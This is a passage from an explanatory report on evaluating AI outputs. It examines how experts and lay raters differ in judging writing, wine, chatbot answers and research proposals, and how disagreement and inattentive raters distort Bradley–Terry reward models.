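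General readers may have liked the prompted excerpts because they couldn't see the clichés, or they may have seen the clichés and not minded them. The disagreement may also have come from the trained readers, who could have recognised the signs of AI authorship and marked the excerpts down for that. More than one of these explanations can be true.

If general readers overlook the clichés, they should do badly even on questions that leave little room for taste. The style task comes closest to testing this, because readers had to match an excerpt to an original passage rather than pick a favourite. Trained readers judged the prompted GPT-4o's excerpt to be the closer match only 32% of the time, while general readers were almost evenly split (53%). General readers apparently did not notice what had led trained readers to reject the excerpt. But some may have picked the excerpt they liked better,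 since their judgements of style and quality were correlated (0.52).

General readers also noticed style. When the imitation came from a fine-tuned model, they picked it as the closer match 80% of the time, slightly more often than trained readers did. They seem to be less sensitive to style than trained readers, missing small differences but noticing large ones.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o affected general readers' answers about style much more than their answers about quality. The share who found the AI excerpt closer in style rose from 53% with the prompted model to 80% with the fine-tuned one, but the share who found it better written rose only from 62% to 70%. Among trained readers, both figures rose by around 40 percentage points. This suggests that general readers noticed much of what fine-tuning had changed, but that it had little effect on their opinion of the writing.

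This is the best evidence in the study for a difference in standards, but it has two weaknesses. The prompted models imitated 50 authors and the fine-tuned models imitated only 30 of them, so the comparison is approximate. Fine-tuning also changed more than the clichés, so general readers may have matched the excerpts by an author's slang or favourite words without noticing that the stock phrases had gone.

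It is reasonable to suspect that trained readers were reacting to AI authorship, although nobody told them which excerpts came from a model. The researchers mention that some writers refused to take part because the project came from AI researchers, so those who joined had reason to expect AI text. In the interviews, one writer said that "you want to always be picking the person", and another had expected to be better at telling AI writing apart. Both spoke after the researchers had revealed who or what wrote each excerpt, so their remarks are weak evidence of what the writers were thinking as they judged.

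Such a suspicion can change the experience itself. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg et al., 2008) describes an experiment in which people tasted beer with added vinegar. Those who learned about the vinegar before tasting gave lower ratings than those who learned about it afterwards, even though both groups knew when they rated the beer. A reader who suspects after two sentences that a model wrote the text may likewise find the rest of it worse.

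The reversal after fine-tuning fits this explanation. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and trained readers went from mostly rejecting the AI excerpts to mostly preferring them. But one would also expect this reversal if the prompted excerpts were badly written and fine-tuning improved them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to explain the trained readers' dislike with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. With the prompted models, trained readers' estimated chance of choosing an excerpt as better written fell from 69% when Pangram gave it an AI-likeness score of 0.1 to 31% at a score of 0.9. Among general readers, it rose from 44% to 56%. The researchers then measured each excerpt's cliché density, the percentage of its words that belonged to clichés.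 A language model suggested the clichés, and two of the researchers checked its list. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The analysis only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning worked by removing stylistic quirks that trained readers penalise. Pangram, an AI detector, scored nearly all of the human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all of the prompted AI excerpts close to 1, so its score mostly records whether a human or an AI wrote the text. The link between score and preference therefore mostly restates the finding that trained readers preferred the human excerpts, and doesn't show that they recognised the AI ones. Clichés also explain only about a sixth of the link. After fine-tuning, few excerpts had high scores, so there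 was little left for clichés to explain.

Two other results suggest that trained readers were judging more than authorship. Pangram detected almost all of the prompted excerpts, which must include nearly all of Claude's. Yet trained readers chose Claude's excerpts as better written more than twice as often as GPT-4o's. Claude's style may have been harder for people to recognise, but it may also have been better.

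The stronger result is that trained readers agreed more about quality after fine-tuning. Their κ rose to 0.67, meaning that two of them agreed on about 84% of pairs. Overall they were fairly evenly divided between human and AI text (58% for AI), so they were consistently choosing the AI excerpt in some pairs and the human one in others. If they had only been penalising signs of AI, they should have agreed less once those signs had largely disappeared. They must have shared some other standard for judging the prose, though not necessarily a good one.

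It may also be wrong to separate clichés completely from signs of AI. The researchers define clichés as phrases that have lost their impact through overuse, so whether a phrase is a cliché depends partly on how much the reader has read. A writing teacher who sees the same simile in every other student essay will be tired of it, while someone who meets it for the first time may find it fresh. Both perceive the words correctly, but the teacher has a lower opinion of the simile. In such cases, the readers' different experience causes both the difference in perception and the difference in standards.

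Researchers could separate the explanations better by editing the texts. They could insert GPT-4o's stock phrases into human excerpts and see whether trained readers mark down the edited excerpts as much as they did the AI ones. They could also ask general readers to underline any phrases they had seen many times before, then choose between the excerpts. Readers who underline the clichés and still prefer the text that contains them have a different standard from trained readers, while those who underline nothing have either missed the clichés or not read enough to find them stale.

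### Profiles of 101 readers

Marco and colleagues looked for different standards in a wider range of material. They combined five existing datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most. They then sorted the readers into two groups using only these features, not the readers' backgrounds.

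The groups largely matched the readers' expertise. Business students and Mechanical Turk workers mostly fell into one, critics and professional writers into the other, and literature students into both. For lay readers, the most informative features included sentence length and complexity, variety of vocabulary and readability. The stories they preferred tended to have elaborate sentences but remain easy to read. For experts, the range of themes, sentence rhythm and variations in emotional tone mattered more. These differences are similar to the reasons readers gave in the study of imitations, although the lay readers' liking for longer sentences doesn't fit the complaint about Wallace.

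The study also reports that readers' preference for AI stories ranged from 58% among the business students to 2% among one group of experts. This range is weak evidence of differences between the readers, because the groups read different things. The business students compared film synopses by ordinary people with synopses by a small language model. The experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which are now very old models. The business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories if they had been given the same comparison.

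The same problem affects the profiles. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories that person read, so two people with identical tastes could get different profiles from different stories. Somewhat reassuringly, the two datasets with lay readers grouped together, as did the two with critics and writers, even though the material differed. But the two expert datasets had only 13 readers between them.

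The profiles also cannot show why a feature matters less to one group. If sentence rhythm does not help predict lay readers' choices, those readers may not notice it or may not care about it. Marco and colleagues treat such differences as differences in what readers value, and argue against a single standard of good writing. Their data are equally compatible with some readers missing things they would value if they noticed them.

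### Expensive wine

Blind wine tastings face the same difficulty, and some experimenters have tested perception and preference separately. Goldstein and colleagues discuss experiments by Weil, who used the odd-one-out design of the triangle test. One experiment compared wines from a good and a bad vintage, and the other compared a producer's regular and reserve bottlings. The prices differed by a factor of about ten. Tasters were right 41% of the time in the first experiment and 40% in the second, when guessing would give 33%. Those who chose correctly were about equally likely to prefer either wine.

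Weil's results are good evidence that the difference is hard to taste, but much weaker evidence about whether people who can taste it share the experts' standard, because most of the tasters who chose correctly may have been guessing. If some people could reliably taste the difference and everyone else guessed, a success rate of 41% means that only about 11% or 12% could taste it. Nearly three quarters of the correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and lucky guessers have no particular reason to prefer the better wine. Even if everyone who could taste the difference had preferred the better wine, only about 64% of the people with correct answers would have preferred it.

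Goldstein and colleagues had a much larger sample. They analysed 6,175 ratings that 506 people gave to 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people serving knew which wine was which. Tasters rated each wine from 1 (bad) to 4 (great), and about 12% of them had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. The lines that best fit the ratings are

$$\text{untrained: } 2.337-0.048\ln(\text{price}),\qquad \text{trained: } 1.889+0.090\ln(\text{price})$$

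If one wine costs ten times as much as another, untrained tasters should score it about four points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained tasters about seven points higher. Trained tasters should give lower scores than untrained tasters to wines under $25.70 and higher scores to wines above that price.

Untrained tasters' ratings fell slightly as price rose. Their ratings would have stayed flat if they had noticed nothing that goes with price, so the decline suggests that they did taste something in expensive wine but judged it by a different standard from trained tasters and liked it a little less. The effect is very small, since price and training together explain only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. The upward slope for trained tasters is also uncertain, being significant only at the 10% level, but there is stronger evidence that the two slopes differ (p = 0.015).

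It is unclear whether the training caused this difference. Goldstein and colleagues ask whether trained tasters acquired their taste or whether people with a certain natural ability are more likely to take wine courses. The same question applies to the creative-writing students, because selective programmes had admitted them for their writing.

Price is also a questionable measure of a wine's quality, because experts help to set it. Good ratings from the critic Robert Parker raised the price of Bordeaux wines. A wine course that taught people to like what critics like would therefore also teach them to like expensive wine, whether or not the critics were right. (Wine experts also often disagree with one another.)

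Trained readers may have learned the taste of their own writing programmes in a similar way. The human excerpts came from the same few American programmes as their judges, and two of the writers complained in interviews that these programmes make everyone write alike. A shared style could explain part of the trained readers' early preference for the human excerpts. But it can't be their only standard, because the same readers later preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts to their own colleagues'.

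## How far experts agree, and when their judgement can be trusted

The trained readers in the imitation study may have agreed partly because they shared an education, and the same could be true of any experts whose verdicts developers treat as the correct answers. An expert's label is more useful than a lay rater's only if the expert is right more often, and degrees, experience and confidence are indirect evidence of that.

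### Expertise as performance

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* ties expertise to performance that is reproducible and better than other people's. By this standard, a statistician is an expert on the checkout pair if they choose Answer A and keep choosing the sound answer in similar pairs. A doctorate makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Long experience doesn't guarantee it either, since the dog experts named breeds far less readily than birdwatchers named species. Confidence is no better a guide. The programmers who judged AI-generated assertions were much less accurate on the incorrect ones than on the correct ones, but about equally confident on both.

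Larrick and Feiler explain that experience builds expertise only when people get immediate, accurate feedback, which requires a predictable task. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached much the same conclusion, although Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement and Klein studied professionals, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that the likely quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. People can still develop real skill at tasks that involve luck. Poker players, for example, never know the next card, but good play reliably improves their chances.

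Peeking at test results meets both conditions for a statistician. Repeated looks affect the results in a mathematically regular way, and the statistician can get feedback within seconds by simulating thousands of tests of two identical pages and counting how many ever reach significance. The shop owner who follows Answer B doesn't get this feedback.

Many professions offer less feedback than this. *Competence in Experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared research on different professions. Livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots performed well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and psychiatrists performed poorly. Physicians appeared on both lists, depending on the task. Experts tended to perform well when they judged stable things, faced similar cases repeatedly and found out how they did, and poorly when they had to predict human behaviour. *Expertise*, an online chapter on decision-making,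 gives the example of recruiters and admissions officers, who typically don't see how their choices turn out.

People who rate AI answers get hardly any feedback. A physician who labels an answer about chest pain never learns whether the patient recovered, and usually there is no real patient. Any skill physicians have at spotting mistakes has to come from their other work, so it will be greatest for the kinds of mistake whose consequences they see in practice.

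The simplest requirement of expert judgement is that experts reproduce their own verdicts, and even a respected profession such as wine judging can do badly on it. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Hodgson gave each panel of judges a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. He tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

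A rater's inconsistency limits how accurate they can be, and this limit can be calculated without knowing the right answers. If a rater sees the same preference pairs twice and changes their choice on a fifth of them, one of the two choices must be wrong for each of those pairs, so at least a tenth of their choices are wrong. Consistency doesn't show that a rater is accurate, since someone who always picks the friendlier answer will repeat their choices perfectly.

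### Two experts and two crowdworkers

Most preference data contains only one label per pair, or leaves out who supplied the labels, so it can't show how far experts agree. MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, is an exception. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 preference pairs, which compare answers from six language models. Jha (2026) used it in *Whose Gold?* to find out how much the choice of raters matters.

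The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. This includes cases where one expert preferred an answer and the other called a tie, so they may have picked opposite winners less often than that. It is still a lot of disagreement for labels that developers might treat as correct.

Disagreement between experts also makes it harder to compare them with crowdworkers. When two experts disagree, there is no majority view, so the researcher has to choose a tie-breaking rule. Jha tried several, and experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the pairs, depending on the rule.

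To avoid such rules, Jha looked separately at the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Even there, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of pairs, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%. (The 2.5% and the 9.2% describe essentially the same 265 or so pairs. Under the rule that gave 2.5%, every split counts as a tie, so only unanimous groups can contradict each other, but the total includes all 10,461 pairs.)

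The 2,885 pairs make up 27.6% of the data and are not a typical sample, because raters are more likely to be unanimous when one answer is obviously better. Jha therefore treats 9.2% as a minimum and expects experts and crowdworkers to contradict each other more often on the pairs left out. This is plausible, because people who disagree among themselves are unlikely to agree more with another group.

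Chance alone could produce a figure close to 9.2%, however, so it should not be read as the share of pairs where expertise changes the answer. Suppose experts and crowdworkers were equally able, there were no ties, and every rater picked the better answer 82% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two raters would disagree on about 30% of the pairs. Where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. A fairer test would compare the 9.2% with the figure for two pairs of crowdworkers, or two pairs of experts, which would require four raters of the same kind per item.

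Jha found a similar pattern in a second dataset, MT-Bench, where the two groups were the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited. In the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group was made up of crowd workers, so this also suggests that much of the disagreement has little to do with expertise.

### The same ranking from different labels

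Despite this disagreement, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order. One might conclude that the labels are reliable enough and that it doesn't matter much whom developers hire.

A ranking of models can be correct even when many of the labels are wrong, because it depends only on averages. Suppose one model should win 70% of its comparisons and another should win 60%. If raters guess at random on 40% of the comparisons and judge the rest correctly, the models will win about 62% and 56%. The order is still right, although a fifth of the labels are wrong. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so it is trained on all of these mistakes.

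The models' ranking is also reliable only if their win rates are far enough apart. Replacing experts with crowdworkers changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models swap places when the change favours the lower-ranked one by more than the gap between them. In MultiPref the gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the two models separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping, although they did not.

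The gaps between models shrink as more are added to a leaderboard. Jha calculates that changing the raters would move at least one model with a probability of 28% on a leaderboard of six, 86% on one of ten and more than 99.9% on one of twenty. The exact figures are doubtful. The 28% assumes that the six models are evenly spaced, but one pair on the real leaderboard has a 38% chance of changing order, so the chance that any model moves must be at least that high. Still, a change of raters is more likely to alter the ranking when there are more models, and popular leaderboards compare far more than six.

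The choice of raters also matters for AI judges. Jha had three small open models judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs and compared their verdicts with each group's majority label.

| AI judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three models agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. How often a judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences in training, but could not test this without information about their training data. The difference could also arise if the expert labels were noisier, since any judge will match noisy labels less often.

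These differences are small compared with the judges' inconsistency. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed their preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs. The figures in the table come from pairs where each judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

### Three psychiatrists

Some disagreement between experts persists even when they share a rubric and have time to practise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and discussing practice ratings. They then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

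The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation from some raters being stricter overall, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ is all other variation, including mistakes. The overall ICC was 0.27, and ICCs for single factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. By a common guideline, anything under 0.40 is poor. Raters disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

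The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. In an interview afterwards, C explained that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested seeking professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

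Both psychiatrists could presumably see whether a response contained the reminder, but they disagreed about whether it should. More raters or better instructions for reading the text would not settle that disagreement. If the factor were split into two questions, whether the reminder is present and whether its absence matters, the psychiatrists would probably agree almost perfectly on the first, and their disagreement would show in their answers to the second.

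Jafari and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a clash between three legitimate schools of thought. Psychiatrist A put safety first, B cared most about whether a response would keep someone engaged and lead them to seek help, and C emphasised the user's cultural context. The interviews make this believable, but with only one psychiatrist per school, nobody can tell a school's standards from an individual's habits. The harm scores are also hard to interpret. C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, which the researchers take to mean that C saw the most danger, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw the least.

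Another statistic in the study exaggerates the conflict between raters. For boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 means chance level, was −0.20. A constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, though the researchers describe the result as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had rated any response above another. Preference pairs largely avoid this problem, because someone who is strict with both answers can still say which is better.

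Averaging is the usual remedy for unreliable scores. If a single rater's reliability is $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.27$, averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises reliability to about 0.53. It would take nine psychiatrists to exceed 0.75, the guideline's threshold for excellent reliability, and 32 for boundaries alone. Hiring nine would make sense if the disagreement were noise. But if they belong to different schools, the average will be a compromise that depends on how many from each school the company hired. Jafari and colleagues object that such a compromise may match no clinician's judgement. A developer can't tell from a 3 for boundaries, halfway between A's 4 and C's 2, whether to include the reminder.

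Experts' own accounts of their standards can be unreliable too. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They edited the model using each expert's professional background, then added the criteria that the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria moved the model's scores further from the expert's own for seven of the experts and closer for only one. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, so it may have used the criteria badly. But Lin and colleagues point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. C's explanation is easier to believe, because the scores for boundaries fit it so well.

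### Near ties

Experts may also disagree because two answers are about equally good. In the model used for the checkout pair, two raters with independent noise agree more often as the difference in quality grows:

| Difference in quality, in units of noise | Each picks the better answer | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% |

The raters are equally able in every row, so a low agreement rate may be due more to the pairs than to the raters' ability. The same applies to the psychiatrists. If most of the chatbot responses were of similar quality, the numerator of the ICC would be small however good the raters were.

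Near ties matter less than errors, because choosing the slightly worse of two good answers does little harm. They become a problem when someone uses them to judge the raters. A company that sees 54% agreement might dismiss a competent team or conclude that a subject is too subjective to judge.

Near ties probably don't explain all the disagreement in MultiPref. Jha found that expert and crowdworker labels diverged about equally often whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. This is only indirect evidence, since a much better model can still give a poor answer to a particular prompt.

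### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. To get better labels from experts who disagreed, Baig et al. had four researchers score each proposal independently, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They also asked the researchers to state how confident they were.

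Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements made with strong confidence, though this figure is based on only 65 comparisons. Both figures compare researchers who had not talked to each other, so the increase can't simply come from people giving in to their partner. Across all levels of confidence, however, agreement was slightly lower after discussion, at 49%.

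Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. The last column of the table below lists possible ways to settle each kind of disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weight on importance, tractability or novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
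| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Looking it up |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from a misreading or a gap in one researcher's knowledge, which is unsurprising given that the schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal. Another fifth came from different priorities, as with the psychiatrists. The largest group concerned facts nobody knew yet. In those cases one researcher may well be wrong, but neither can show it without doing the research.

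For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, that researcher favoured the same one 83% of the time. As with the unanimous pairs in MultiPref, these are the clearer cases, so the percentages show that researchers share some standards, but not that they agree 77% of the time about proposals in general.

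The 77% also isn't quite accuracy, although Baig and colleagues use that word, because the label it refers to is another researcher's opinion. If every pair has a correct answer, and researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, then their accuracy $a$ satisfies

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.77$$

which gives about 87%. If they share the same mistaken beliefs, the true figure could be much lower.

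AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them 41% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so most of these scores are compatible with guessing. With so few pairs, it is also hard to tell which models are better.

Fable 5's errors were systematic. It was right about 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different prompts, which implies about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. Under the rubric, neither researchers nor models were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models did. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on the same-prompt pairs rose by 17 points. The models relied too much on a cue that was easy to check, as lay raters do with polish.

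For GDPval (2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with work by people in the same occupation. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, and two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors (72.6%). This doesn't show that the professionals were no better at judging than the contractors, because comparing two legal briefs is a different task from comparing everyday chatbot answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which uses rubrics by 262 physicians, includes a smaller version limited to criteria that several physicians agreed were relevant. These criteria are easier to defend, but they leave out questions on which physicians are divided.

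### Beyond the available experts

Errors in expert labels also limit what a benchmark can measure. If the TASTE labels are 87% accurate, a model that always identified the better proposal would score only 87%. A model that copied the researchers' mistakes as well as their correct judgements could score higher, so the scores alone would not show which model had better judgement.

One way around this is to judge by results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test chooses the experiments, a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them, and the score depends on how well the resulting solution works. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half as much computation, although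 the uncertainty is large (the experts used an estimated 2.3 times as much, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37).

The experts competed with the models rather than judging them, so a model could beat an expert without any rater having to recognise that its choices were better. However, TasteVal gives the models a fixed problem, so it doesn't test their judgement of whether a problem is worth solving, which is much of what the TASTE researchers were assessing. Some research produces no result within a useful time. Baig and colleagues give the example of forecasting the risks from future AI systems. The results of a psychiatrist's advice may take months to appear, and they also depend on much else in the patient's life.

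In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the judge. A proof assistant such as Lean requires the author to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on style or reputation, and it works even on a proof that no mathematician understands. Programmers can use the same method to show that software meets its specification, as in the study of bug fixes.

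People still have to judge whether the theorem is the right one. One could formally prove that a test with a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time when the pages sell equally well and the owner looks once. If someone attached this proof to Answer B, which tells the owner to look every day, the computer would find no mistake, because the proof itself is correct. A reader would have to notice that the theorem assumes a single look, which takes the same knowledge as spotting the flaw in Answer B.

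Most work doesn't yet require judges better than the best experts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. For tasks like these, people who know the work can still find the faults if they have enough time to look.

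## What a reward model learns from raters who miss the flaw

Many preference labels come from people who lack the knowledge or the time to spot subtle flaws. What a reward model learns from these labels depends on how the raters choose when they miss a flaw. If they guess, their labels weaken the evidence against the flawed answer, but if they all lean towards the more polished answer, their labels can favour the flawed one.

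### Scores for the checkout pair

Written as a formula, the Bradley–Terry model is:

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between them into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only gaps matter, because adding ten points to both scores changes no probability, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. If a share $p$ of many labels favours Answer A, the best-fitting gap is

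$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Most pairs get only one label, but a reward model learns from thousands of pairs. So $p$ is best understood as the share of labels favouring the sound answer across all pairs like the checkout pair.

Suppose experts choose A 90% of the time but supply only a tenth of the labels, and lay raters supply the rest. If the lay raters guess at random, the share of all labels that favor A is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%.

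| Who supplies the labels | Labels for A | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% experts, 90% lay raters who guess | 54% | 0.16 |
| 10% experts, 90% lay raters who choose A 40% of the time | 45% | −0.20 |

A reward model trained on the guessers' labels still scores A higher, but only slightly. If it has also learned from labels on other prompts to add 0.3 points for a friendly opening, it may score B higher instead.

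When lay raters lean towards B because of its polish, the flawed answer scores higher. If experts choose A 90% of the time and lay raters choose it 40% of the time, experts would have to supply more than 20% of the labels to reverse this, since $0.9e+0.4(1-e)$ exceeds 0.5 only when the experts' share $e$ exceeds 0.2. If lay raters chose A only 30% of the time, experts would need to supply more than a third. These shares refer to labels on pairs with this kind of flaw, so a company that spends a fifth of its budget on experts gains nothing here if they all label legal questions.

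A common way to clean up labels is to ask several people about each pair and keep the majority's choice. The table shows the effect if the raters choose independently.

| One rater chooses A | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 54% | 56% | 57% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

For the raters at 40%, the gap is −0.41 with single labels and −0.77 with majorities of five, so the developer pays five times as much for a reward model that scores the flawed answer higher by a wider margin.

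Some methods allow raters to differ. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the gap between the answers' scores by a number for each rater, called the rater's reliability. A guesser has a reliability of 0. A rater who chooses A, the better answer, 40% of the time would need a reliability of about −0.2, which would mean they usually choose the worse answer on every subject. That is wrong for a rater who follows polish, because they do well whenever the better answer is also more polished. Liu and colleagues similarly object that one number cannot describe a rater who is reliable on some prompts but not on others.

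Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. In direct preference optimisation, developers train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues show that this method still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, with an implicit score based on how much more probable an answer has become since training began. With the same 45% of labels favouring A, training would push the language model towards B.

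### Close pairs and hidden flaws

An even split of labels can come from a near tie or from a flaw that nobody saw. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases by describing a rater's choice with three quantities:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the rater would find after working through everything relevant. $\beta$ is attention, meaning how much of that difference affects the choice. $\eta$ is a default, such as a pull towards the first answer or the neater one, which would exist even if the rater took in none of the content. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty of the same name in InstructGPT's training.)

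The equation comes from economic models in which information takes effort to acquire, and people use less of it when it takes more effort. In the simplest of these models, $\beta$ is one divided by the effort required per unit of information. A statistician can see what is wrong with B's stopping rule with almost no effort, while a lay rater might need an afternoon with a textbook.

Xing calls a pair "hard because close" when $\Delta$ is small and "hard because hidden" when $\Delta$ is large but $\beta$ is near zero. Raters split about evenly on both kinds of pair, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives the two responses in each pair nearly equal scores. For the checkout pair, the scores therefore do not discourage peeking.

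One might hope to work out from the labels which case applies. Xing proves that this is impossible in general, because the labels reveal only the sum $\eta+\beta\Delta$. Suppose that 40% of raters choose A, which gives log-odds of −0.41. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | $\eta$ | $\beta$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is much better, but raters see none of the difference and follow polish | −0.41 | 0 | 2.20 |
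| A is much better, and raters see a little of the difference but follow polish more strongly | −0.63 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| B is slightly better, and raters see this | 0 | 1 | −0.41 |

Telling the rows of the table apart requires information from outside the labels, such as an answer key or an experiment that changes what raters attend to. A million more labels of the same kind would only make the −0.41 estimate more precise, and a larger reward model would not help either.

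### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Low attention can also distort a ranking when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Xing's example has three answers, here called X, Y and Z, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, so most raters choose the better answer in each pair, but the size of the majority depends on how easy the difference is to see.

Suppose Z is a copy of Y with one glaring mistake, which raters spot at once when they see the two side by side. X takes a different approach, so its advantages over Y and Z are harder to judge. The table uses one of the settings Xing considers, in which developers collect the same number of labels for each pair.

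| Pair | Raters who choose the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 60% | 47% |
| Y and Z | 88% | 75% |
| X and Z | 60% | 73% |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although 60% of raters correctly preferred X to Y.

This happens because the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores have to add up. The log-odds are 0.4 for X over Y and 2.0 for Y over Z, so they should be 2.4 for X over Z, which means raters would choose X 92% of the time. They actually chose it 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of only 0.4. No set of scores fits all three pairs, so the fit spreads the mismatch among them. Y gains the most because it won its easy comparison with Z by so much.

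The ranking reverses only if raters' attention is quite uneven. In this example, they pay ten times as much attention to the difference between Y and Z as to the difference between X and Z. If attention were equally low everywhere, all the gaps would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same.

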